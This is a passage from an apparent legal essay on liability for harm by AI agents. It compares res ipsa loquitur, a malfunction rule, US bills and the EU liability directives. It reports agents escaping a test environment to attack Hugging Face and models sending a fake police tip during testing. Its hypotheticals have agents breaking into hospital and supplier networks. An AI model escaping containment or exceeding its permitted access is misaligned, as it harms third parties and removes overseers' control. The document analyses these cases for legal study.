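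The California Supreme Court used the doctrine to draw out hidden evidence in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with a pain near his shoulder, where the muscles later wasted away. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him, and none of them had controlled everything that happened to him. The court held that everyone who had charge of his body, or of the instruments that might have hurt him, could be called on to explain their conduct. Otherwise a patient could recover only if the staff chose to reveal who was at fault.

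At the retrial, every defendant who testified reported seeing nothing that could have caused the injury, and the judge found against all the defendants. Ybarra received compensation, but nobody found out how he was injured. Courts have mostly limited the ruling to patients injured while unconscious.

The hospital's position is a little like Ybarra's, because the developer has the evaluation results, the customer has the agent's instructions, and neither has much reason to volunteer them. But if the developer really doesn't know why its model attacked, pressing it to explain would lead to a judgment but no explanation, as happened in Ybarra's case.

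### Misuse, unlawful agents and unexplained harm

Suppose first that a criminal directs the agent to attack the hospital. The hospital fails the control test because the criminal chose the target and gave the orders, and a claimant has to eliminate other responsible causes. Section 17 doesn't help the hospital either, because the ordinary explanation for a crime committed with a general-purpose tool is the criminal's intention, and a determined criminal may get past safeguards that any prudent developer would have thought adequate. This is usually the right result, but it means that even a hospital attacked with the help of a model that had no safeguards at all must prove the developer's carelessness directly.

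The original example, in which the agent breaks in while doing a routine job, looks more promising. But the customer wrote the instructions and connected the agent to its tools, and so shared control with the developer. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, makes the more general point that responsibility is shared because both the developer and the deploying user shape a model's behaviour. The control test is easier to meet when the developer is the one running the model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment, so there was no customer to share the blame.

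Even then, control shows only who was in charge of the model. Ramakrishnan observes that control does little to distinguish cases that suggest negligence from those that do not. A developer has the same control over its model whether it ran every sensible test or none.

The section 17 test is better, but there is little experience to apply it with. People know roughly why barrels fall out of windows, but nobody has a comparable idea of why agents break into networks, and Eastland reports that there are few precedents on how careful AI companies have to be. OpenAI is not the only leading developer whose models have misbehaved. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic has disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Such incidents might mean that the whole industry is careless, or that even careful developers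 cannot yet prevent them, in which case the inference fails. An expert could help a court decide, but the hospital would then be paying for testimony that the doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

Cases where nobody knows how the harm happened are even harder. If the scanners fail a day after the agent worked on the network, and nobody can tell whether the agent, a faulty update or a technician was responsible, the hospital can meet neither test. It cannot eliminate the other causes, and nobody can say what usually causes an accident of an unknown type.

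The hospital has a stronger case if it can prove from the logs that the agent wiped the software but nobody, including the developer, can say why. Byrne did not know why the barrel fell either, but Pollock could assume that somebody in the warehouse could have prevented the fall by taking ordinary care. A developer, however, may have been unable to discover its model's tendency to do this by any reasonable test. The doctrine excuses a claimant from showing which careless act caused the harm, but there must still be good reason to think that one did.

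### Ramakrishnan's behavioral malfunction

Under Ramakrishnan's more specific malfunction rule, a plaintiff can reach a jury by showing that a model's behaviour was plainly wrong, without an expert or any other evidence of fault. A stronger version would also shift the burden of persuasion on breach to the developer.

The examples are a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting against him, after which he kills her. Both resemble allegations in current lawsuits. Ramakrishnan expects that most such claimants could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but the cost and uncertainty of finding it lower the settlements they can get and may stop some from suing. Many states already have a similar rule in product liability law, where an obvious malfunction can be enough evidence of a defect to reach a jury.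 However, some states may decide that AI models are not products, and product liability generally does not cover a model that escapes during a developer's internal testing, because nobody has sold or distributed it.

Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, and courts could use either or both. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it behaves much as a human agent would, in a way that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it. Under the second, a model malfunctions if it violates a clear or concrete safety expectation of its user or of third parties. The hospital's case satisfies both definitions. An agent that accidentally deletes the records it was asked to back up might satisfy only the second, because a human who did that might have committed no crime or intentional tort, but the customer clearly expected the records to survive.

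Read literally, the definition of wrongdoing also covers an agent that obeys a criminal's order to break into the hospital, since a human who obeyed would be guilty too. This breadth fits poorly with Ramakrishnan's own argument that liability for misuse should take into account the benefits that capable models bring to everyone else. A court could avoid the problem by requiring that the user did not intend the conduct.

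One reason for the rule is that a bad malfunction supports a strong inference of fault. On Ramakrishnan's account, either the developer failed to take some precaution that would have revealed a highly significant risk, or it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But the developer may instead have taken every reasonable precaution and found nothing. How likely that is depends on how common careless releases are and how much more dangerous they are than careful ones. Let *c* be the share of releases that are careless, and suppose that a careless release is *r* times as likely as a careful one to lead to a break-in. The probability that a given break-in followed a careless release is then

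*cr* / (*cr* + 1 − *c*).

If 10 per cent of releases are careless and carelessness makes a break-in twenty times as likely, the probability that a release was careless, given a break-in, is about 69 per cent. If carelessness makes a break-in only five times as likely, the probability falls to about 36 per cent. With *c* at 10 per cent, *r* has to exceed nine before carelessness is the more likely explanation. These figures are invented, and nobody has the real ones. The lack of real figures matters less when the rule only takes a case to the jury than when it shifts the burden of persuasion.

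Ramakrishnan's other main reason is the shortage of independent experts. Former employees of the frontier laboratories founded many of the leading organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities, and they make up most of the staff. They may still hold shares in their old employers, and they have friends there. Their organisations also depend on the developers' voluntary cooperation for access to the models. Academics, too, have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A claimant could therefore have all the necessary documents and still find nobody willing to explain them to a jury.

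A malfunction rule gets such a claimant's case to the jury, but the claimant still lacks an expert witness. If the developer's experts testify that it did everything a careful laboratory would do, and nobody contradicts them, jurors may well decline to infer negligence. Only the stronger version gives the claimant much protection against this.

Ramakrishnan is most troubled by the objection that claimants would have less reason to investigate a company if they only had to show what its model did. Some scholars favour negligence over strict liability because a claimant who must prove fault has to investigate, and the findings damage the company's reputation and sometimes prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan replies that it is arguably wrong to burden a victim who probably has a good claim for the sake of a public benefit. Claimants would also still investigate, because punitive damages depend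 on how badly the defendant behaved. For example, in a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, his estate alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch a model a day before Google's.

The moral point is persuasive, but the lawsuits are weak evidence for the prediction. Claimants filed them under existing law, which gives them every reason to allege specific carelessness, so the lawsuits show little about what claimants would do if they no longer had to allege it. The argument from punitive damages is better, though it is weaker for claims that settle early and in private.

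### What each presumption would catch

The malfunction rule depends on what the model did, while the proposed presumption depends on what the developer failed to do. Both apply in the hospital's case, but it is easy to think of cases where only one does.

Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to reorder vaccines. The supplier's computer refuses the order, so the agent breaks into the supplier's system to force it through and disables the refrigeration, ruining a million dollars' worth of stock. The developer has kept every promise in its framework, including one to test for cyberattack ability, so the proposed presumption does not apply. The supplier can still reach a jury under the malfunction rule, because a human who did what the agent did would have committed a crime.

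Now suppose a developer promises in its safety code that no employee will be able to copy its model's weights without a colleague's approval, but never sets up the control. An employee sells a copy to a criminal gang, which uses the model to look for flaws in a common piece of hospital software. The model finds one, as it would for any security researcher, and the gang uses the flaw to shut down a hospital. The model's behavior was lawful and expected, so there was no malfunction. But because the developer departed from its code, the proposed presumption would require the developer to justify the missing control. The hospital would still have to prove that the control would have stopped the sale.

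The malfunction rule is easier for victims to use because they can often see what a model did, whereas a departure may be visible only inside the company. The rule also covers developers that have no code, and a developer cannot avoid it by deleting a promise. A departure, however, gives the court a specific failure to examine. A jury that knows about the missing approval can ask why the developer never introduced it, instead of having to guess from the vaccines alone what a more careful developer would have done.

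A legislature could combine the two by letting any malfunction take a case to the jury, but shifting the burden of persuasion only if the developer had also departed from a clause meant to prevent that kind of harm. This would reserve the heavier burden for cases with evidence about both the model and the developer.

### Bills that start from the system's conduct

Legislators have already proposed rules that depend on what an AI system did. The table sets three of these ideas beside the proposed presumption.

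| Proposal | What the victim proves | What follows | How the developer can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction rule, weaker version | The model behaved in a clearly flawed way | The jury may find breach | With any evidence of care |
| Rhode Island House bill, 2025 | The model did something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal in a human, which its user neither intended nor could reasonably have anticipated | The developer is liable whatever care it took | By proving that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job |
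| Federal AI LEAD Act | The incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and had no other sole cause | The jury may infer a defect | With evidence of another cause |
| Proposed presumption | The developer departed from its safety code | The court presumes breach | By showing that it took reasonable care |

Rhode Island's Senate received its version, S0358, in February 2025. The sponsor, Victoria Gu, told What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, that the bill dealt with accidental harm, where a system "does something harmful that the user never intended". AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the bill as making developers liable for injuries their models caused to people who were not users, if the model's actions would count as negligent or intentional in a human. A developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care. In March 2025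 a committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

S0358 contains a rebuttable presumption, but it concerns the machine's state of mind, not the developer's carelessness. Many torts and crimes require intent, which is hard to apply when software caused the harm. Stanciuc reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law". The bill would fill this gap by treating the system as if it had the mental state the claim requires.

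A House bill from the same session, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), contains such a presumption. If a human who acted as the system did would have had the relevant mental state, the law presumes that the system had it too, and the burden of persuasion shifts to the developer, as Morgan recommended. The developer may not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states. The hospital would win under this bill without mentioning the skipped test, because it was not a user of the model, and the customer neither intended the break-in nor could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions derived from them.

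A new House bill in February 2026 removed the size threshold and extended the protection to users, but gave developers a stronger defence. Under that bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a developer that proves its model met the human standard of care would have an absolute defence, even to common-law claims. This would conflict with the proposed presumption. In the case of the stolen weights, the developer could argue that its model performed as well as a human security researcher, and might escape liability for the careless security that allowed the theft.

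Among bills in Congress, the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, comes closest to res ipsa loquitur. It would treat AI systems as products and let a jury infer a defect from the kind of incident, without proof of a specific flaw. The defect must have existed when the developer sold or distributed the system, so the inference would not cover an attack during internal testing. The bill would also make a developer liable if its system failed to conform to an express warranty, which it defines broadly enough to include any material promise about the product. A promise that a model will refuse to attack networks might qualify. A promise to test the model probably would not, because it describes the developer's conduct rather than the model's.

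A proposal from October 2026 deals more directly with liability for agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. According to Stanciuc, a developer's liability under the bill would depend on whether it put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. A claimant would therefore still have to prove a lack of care.

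Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would avoid that problem. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc describes it as holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. On that description, a hospital suing under the law would not have to prove breach, so a presumption of negligence would add nothing to its claim.

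## The European Union's presumptions of causality and defect

The proposed presumption would leave the hospital to prove that the skipped test caused the break-in, which may be the weakest part of its case. The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, tried to ease this burden for victims with its *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which would have required national courts to presume that a company's proven fault had caused its AI system to behave as it did. The European Parliament and the national governments never agreed on the text, and the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and member states must write it into their national law by December 9, 2026. It sets out when courts must presume that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

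### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

National laws in Europe usually require a victim to prove fault, damage and the causal link between them. The Commission thought that the opacity and autonomy of AI systems could make this too difficult or too expensive. It considered strict liability for some risky uses, backed by compulsory insurance, and held a public consultation that drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability, while most businesses that replied thought it disproportionate. The Commission settled on rebuttable presumptions, which it called "the least interventionist tool", and promised to reconsider strict liability five years after the new rules took effect.

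Article 3 of the draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, concerned evidence about high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's category for sensitive uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The Act makes companies document these systems but gives victims no right to see the documents. Article 3 would have let a court order a company to hand over relevant evidence if the victim showed that a claim was plausible. A victim who had not yet sued could also have applied, but only after the company had refused a direct request. The court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and to protect trade secrets.

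If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut this with contrary evidence. Refusing a victim's private request for evidence would not raise the presumption. This was the directive's only presumption of breach. It rested on the argument that the company holds the evidence, and that argument also supports the proposed rule. But a developer could avoid the directive's presumption by obeying the court, whereas it cannot undo a departure from its code after the harm has happened.

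Article 4 contained the presumption of causality. Three conditions had to hold:

1. The defendant was at fault, because it had not complied with a duty of care in Union or national law "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The victim had to prove this unless the court had already presumed it under Article 3.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
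3. The victim had proved that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

The court would then presume that the fault had caused the output. The Commission gave the example of a company that lets a system operate outside its permitted area, where the system causes damage. The presumption would not apply to a company that only failed to file documents with a regulator, because that failure could hardly have affected the system's behaviour.

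Further limits depended on the type of system. A victim suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on breaches of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and prompt correction of faults. The presumption would not apply if the provider showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. For any other AI system, the presumption would apply only if the court considered it "excessively difficult" for the victim to prove the causal link.

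The defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. That sounds like Morgan's theory, in which the opponent has to disprove the presumed fact. In explaining the Article 3 presumption, the Commission mentions only submitting contrary evidence, which is closer to Thayer's theory. The draft otherwise left burdens and standards of proof to national law, so courts in different countries might have given the same presumption different strength.

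### Presuming cause and presuming breach

The hospital's case depends on four claims: the developer departed from its code, the departure was careless, the carelessness led the agent to break in, and the break-in did the damage. Under the proposed presumption, a court would presume carelessness from the departure. Under Article 4, once carelessness was established, a court would have presumed that it led to the break-in. Under either rule, the hospital would still have to prove that the break-in did the damage.

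The choice between them matters most when one link is much harder to prove than the other. If an internal email shows that the developer dropped the test only to beat a competitor's launch date, the hospital can easily prove carelessness. The proposed presumption then adds little, but Article 4 would still have helped the hospital answer the argument that the test would have changed nothing. If instead the developer has no record of its reasons, but an expert has rerun the test and shown that it would have exposed the danger, the proposed presumption helps a good deal and Article 4 would have added little.

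The Commission maintained that its directive did not reverse the burden of proof, which was broadly right about causation because the victim had to establish fault first. However, Article 4 also accepted fault that a court had only presumed because the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order. A claimant could therefore have used a presumption of breach to obtain a presumption of causation, and won without proof of either. This is defensible when a company has defied a court, but harder to defend when it has missed a promise in its own framework, perhaps for a good reason. A legislature that wanted to combine the proposed rule with Article 4 would therefore need a better justification than the Commission's.

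### Whether a voluntary code could be a duty of care

Article 4 required the breach of a duty of care, which the draft defined as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law". A company framework does not meet this definition because it is voluntary and no law sets it. Breaking a promise in the framework would not have counted as fault by itself, so the hospital would have had to identify a legal duty with the same content.

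The general duty to take reasonable care would be the most useful. The Commission noted that every national system bases duties of care on some version of how a reasonable person should act, and it left the content of those duties to national courts. A court could consult the developer's framework to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, much as German judges consult private technical standards. The framework would then be evidence of the duty and of what the developer foresaw, but it would not be the duty itself.

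The AI Act might supply a more specific duty. A signatory that departs from the EU Code of Practice may also be breaking the Act, which is certainly Union law, but the hospital would have to prove a breach of the Act itself. The developer would reply that the Act's rules for the most capable models address risks much larger than a $3 million loss, and so were not directly intended to prevent this damage. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which updated the proposal to match the final AI Act, corrected the references to the high-risk rules in Articles 3 and 4 but added nothing about general-purpose models.

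A national statute that ordered developers to follow their own frameworks, as California's SB 53 does, would have made the argument much easier. Breaking the framework would then breach national law, and the parties would instead dispute whether the statute was directly intended to prevent this kind of damage. That condition serves the same purpose as the rule in the case of the drowned sheep.

### The hospital's claim under Article 4

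Suppose the hospital were in an EU country and the directive had become law. That country's law would normally govern the claim, because the damage happened there. The customer's agent was doing a routine office job, so it is probably not a high-risk system. If so, the hospital could not use Article 3 to obtain the developer's files or benefit from the presumption of breach. It would have to prove fault in the ordinary way, with whatever disclosure its national courts allow.

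Assume it succeeds because an expert persuades the judge that a careful developer would have run the cyberattack test, and the broken promise supports the expert's view. The duty to test for cyberattack ability is meant to protect other people's networks from this kind of damage. The logs show that the agent broke in and wiped the scanners' software, which proves that the output caused the harm.

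The hospital must then show a reasonable likelihood that the omission influenced what the agent did. On the invented figures used earlier, the test had about a 45 per cent chance of preventing the break-in, so an American claimant would lose. The draft set no threshold for "reasonably likely", but a court could easily accept 45 per cent.

Finally, the judge would have to find that causation was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission had in mind a victim who has to explain how a human mistake led an opaque system to produce a particular output. Part of the hospital's difficulty is of that kind. The rest is in proving what the company's managers would have done with an alarming test result, and the developer would argue that claimants face this problem whenever they sue over an omission, with or without AI. If the judge agreed, the presumption would not apply.

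If the judge agreed with the hospital, the developer would have to show that its omission could not have caused the damage. Rerunning the test and finding no problem would probably be enough. If the result was alarming, the developer would have to argue that no reasonable response would have stopped the agent, or that it would have released the model anyway, an argument that could damage its reputation. With the presumption, a hospital could therefore have won a claim it would otherwise have lost, but only if it could already prove fault.

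### Why the Commission withdrew it

The worked claim shows two weaknesses in the draft. First, the outcome depends on the terms "reasonably likely" and "excessively difficult", which the text left for judges to interpret. Second, it depends on national concepts of fault, which the Commission deliberately did not harmonise so that its measures would fit into existing legal systems. A court in one member state might find that skipping the test was a fault while a court in another did not, and the presumption would apply only in the first. This was hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim of sparing businesses from differing national rules.

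Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, saw the differences between national liability laws as the reason to legislate. According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he told colleagues that the EU had 27 different liability laws and might combine them, but that he would consider dropping the text if it added no value. *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's history of the proposal, describes a September 2024 study by its research service that recommended covering general-purpose AI and other high-impact systems, mixing fault-based with strict liability, and replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would have reduced the national differences.

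The Commission announced the withdrawal on February 11, 2025. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability* (2025), it cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to propose something else. Voss warned of a "Wild West" approach to AI liability, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, called the decision a setback for Europe's influence over AI governance. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that the proposal's supporters in Parliament blamed the withdrawal on the technology industry's pressure for simpler rules.

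The Parliament was divided, which supports the Commission's explanation. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the proposal, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports. The committee thought a directive was premature while the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were not yet fully in force. The Commission completed the withdrawal in October. The legal affairs committee could still have started the process of challenging it before the EU's Court of Justice, as Bertuzzi (2025) explained that November in *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week*. An overwhelming majority of its members declined, according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

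These events show that a modest presumption can fail politically even after a government has chosen it over stronger measures. They provide little evidence about whether the presumption would have worked, since no court ever applied it.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. Products now expressly include software. Liability does not depend on fault, so a company that took every care can still be liable. A victim must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

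Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. It covers every kind of product, while the withdrawn directive's equivalent covered only high-risk AI. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the disclosure duty is a significant change in countries where parties have traditionally had little access to each other's documents. Courts may order a company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a developer's evaluation logs.

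Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant failed to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the risk of the damage suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

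In technically or scientifically complex cases, a broader provision requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulties proving it after disclosure. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Article 10 draws on earlier case law. In a 2017 case over a Sanofi Pasteur vaccine, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*.

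A breach of a mandatory safety requirement triggers the presumption because of how the law defines a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, so a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule already comes close to meeting the definition. A promise in a voluntary code has no such connection, but it could matter indirectly, because courts must consider how the maker presented the product when they decide what safety people are entitled to expect. If a developer advertises a safeguard that stops its agents from entering other people's networks, the public may be entitled to expect one that works. The public can infer less about the product's safety from a promise to run a test.

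The table sets the two directives beside the proposed rule.

| | Proposed presumption | AI Liability Directive, Article 4 | Product Liability Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A departure from a safety code | Breach of a legal duty that was reasonably likely to have influenced the system | Breach of a mandatory safety requirement, an obvious malfunction, or failure to disclose |
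| What the court presumes | That the developer was careless | That the breach caused the system's output | That the product was defective, and also causation if the damage is typical of the defect |
| How the developer can answer | By showing that it took reasonable care | By showing that the breach could not have caused the damage | By showing that the product was not defective or that something else caused the damage |
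| Who can rely on it | Any victim | Any victim | Individuals only |

The hospital would gain nothing from the Product Liability Directive, and Hugging Face, a company, could not have used it either, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that has at least some private use, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally.

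A patient could. Suppose the agent disabled the scanners, which delayed a woman's stroke treatment and left her with a disability. An agent that breaks into a hospital's systems while doing office work has obviously malfunctioned, so the court should presume a defect once she proves that the malfunction caused her injury. She would not need to know about the skipped test or the developer's framework. If the fault lay in the model, she could sue both the developer, as the maker of a defective component, and the customer that built the agent.

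The developer could defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that skipped an established test which would have revealed the danger could not plausibly argue this, so the skipped test would still matter to this defence. The developer would also escape liability if it proved that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which could exclude many accidents during internal testing.

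The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, so a model released earlier remains under the 1985 rules. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) records that in November Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, and that Bulgaria's draft had not reached its parliament by November 27. In general, a victim cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Patients in late countries will therefore have to rely on the old rules until their parliaments act, unless the new laws apply retroactively,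 as Bulgaria's draft would.

The directive does not define "excessive difficulties", and the national drafts differ on it. Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording, which may make the presumption easier to obtain there. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because member states generally may not adopt stricter or looser rules than it lays down.

For the same reason, no member state could add departures from voluntary codes to the list of events that raise a presumption of defect. But the directive does not affect national liability based on grounds other than a defect, such as negligence. A member state could therefore enact the proposed presumption in its fault-based law, and the hospital could rely on it. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would also have allowed this, since it let states keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

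### The argument over reviving liability rules

The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 revived European political debate over the withdrawn directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed calls for liability rules to incidents during testing, before commercial release. The Parliament debated the global governance of AI on October 22, and the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to legislate again.

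Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to propose the directive again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should treat AI companies the same way. She also wants a liability act covering the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, cited agents that had escaped their testing environments as a reason for stronger safeguards.

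Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped lead the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on "a completely different planet". She argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Her party is not united, however. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Voss proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

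Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but that national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, which already cover certain aspects of liability. Benifei answered, in an interview that Soares quotes, that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims.

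Benifei has the stronger argument, because the Product Liability Directive excludes the hospital, so neither law would compensate it. Kokalari's concern about competitiveness is fair, but it does not clearly count against liability rules. In 2022 the Commission argued that common rules would help AI companies, and estimated that they would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market by reducing legal uncertainty. That estimate is weak evidence because it came from consultants' modelling rather than experience, but in the reported debate Kokalari's side offered no estimate of how much liability rules would harm competitiveness.

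Supporters of new rules also want different things. The Product Liability Directive already lets individuals injured by defective software claim compensation without proving fault, as they could against the maker of an exploding charger. Reviving the old directive, as Agius Saliba wants, would extend help to hospitals and other organisations, but they would still have to prove fault and would get a presumption only on causation. An act like the one van Sparrentak describes could go further by covering a developer whose agents escape during a test.

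## Whether a departure makes fault likely and whether victims can prove it unaided

The European Commission defended its presumptions mainly by arguing that victims could not afford to prove cases about opaque systems. Morgan listed probability and access to evidence as reasons for a presumption, and lawyers often add fairness. Courts presume that a correctly addressed letter arrived because most letters do. They presume that a warehouse keeper was careless if goods went in sound and came out damaged, because only the keeper is likely to know what happened in between. Fairness counts against a party that created the gap in the evidence or invited others to rely on its word.

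All three grounds have some force against a frontier developer. A company that published a promise to win public trust has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt once it has broken the promise. Fairness can therefore explain why the developer should have to answer, but it cannot show that the developer was careless. To presume negligence, a court needs support from probability and access, which supply three premises:

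1. A departure from a safety code makes negligence likely.
2. Victims cannot prove breach at a reasonable cost without help.
3. A developer that took care can show it cheaply.

The case for a presumption of negligence rests partly on probability, so departing from a code must make fault likely. It also rests on access to evidence, so victims must struggle to prove fault unaided, and developers must be able to disprove it easily. If neither side has usable evidence, shifting the burden of proof only changes who loses.

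### How much a departure reveals

Suppose that developers' negligence plays a part in 30 per cent of the accidents in which frontier models harm someone, and that developers departed from their codes in 60 per cent of the negligent cases and 20 per cent of the careful ones. Out of 1,000 accidents, 300 would involve negligence, and 180 of those would also involve a departure. Of the other 700, 140 would involve a departure. By Bayes' rule, evidence of a departure would therefore raise the probability of negligence from 30 per cent to 56 per cent (180 out of 320).

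Now suppose that careful developers depart from the code half the time, because it is out of date or promises more than anyone needs. The number of careful cases with a departure rises from 140 to 350, while the number of negligent ones stays at 180. The probability of negligence after a departure is then 180 out of 530, or 34 per cent, which is barely above the initial estimate of 30 per cent. A court that presumed negligence from a departure would be wrong in about two cases in three.

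In general, let *q* be the share of accidents that involve negligence, *a* the departure rate in negligent cases and *b* the rate in careful ones. The probability of negligence after a departure is

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

A departure makes negligence more likely than not only if *a*/*b* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the share of accidents that involve negligence, and *a* and *b* are the rates of departure in negligent and careful cases. If 30 per cent of accidents involve negligence, departures must be more than 2.3 times as common in negligent cases as in careful ones.

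| Accidents involving negligence | Departures in negligent cases | Departures in careful cases | Negligence after a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 45% | 10% | 66% |

All these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A few hints suggest that departures are fairly common. Anthropic admitted several in its first year under its policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not kept its safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). If careful companies break their codes this often, the first premise is doubtful. But the formula concerns only developers whose models went on to cause harm, and we can infer little about them from these episodes.

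### Which codes deserve the presumption

A departure from a code is stronger evidence of negligence when careful developers rarely depart from it. But a careful developer may miss a deadline, drop an obsolete test, abandon an extravagant promise or switch to a better method. The more often careful developers depart in these ways, the less any other departure suggests negligence.

In the scenario where careful developers depart half the time, suppose that late paperwork and obsolete tests account for 40 of those 50 percentage points, but only 15 of the 60 points in negligent cases. If the rule ignored these lapses, the departure rates would fall to 10 and 45 per cent, and the probability of negligence after a departure would rise from 34 to 66 per cent, as in the last row of the table. A legislature could exclude most such lapses by requiring that the departure be material and that the harm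 be of the kind the clause was meant to prevent.

How strongly a breach suggests fault also depends on how ambitious the code is. Breaking a clause that nearly every competent developer can meet is strong evidence of carelessness, but a company that promised to go further than anyone else may fall short and still match its careful competitors. On probability alone, a shared code written as a minimum therefore deserves the presumption more than an ambitious company framework does. Applying the presumption to a company's own framework is fairer, though, because the company chose its promises more freely than one that signed a collective text.

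A good exceptions procedure also strengthens the inference from departure to fault. Suppose a code lets the developer replace a test if a named officer approves the substitute and records the reasons. A careful developer that changes its method will usually follow that procedure and so comply with the code. Most of the remaining departures will be ones that nobody approved or explained, which are much stronger evidence of fault. Keeping the code up to date strengthens the inference too, because models change every few months and a clause that nobody has reviewed for two years is weak evidence of what care requires.

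On these assumptions, a departure from even a well-drafted code makes fault only 66 per cent likely, so a court that held every departing developer liable would be wrong about a third of the time. The presumption is easier to defend if developers have a real opportunity to prove they took care and if victims need help proving fault.

### What claimants have pleaded without a presumption

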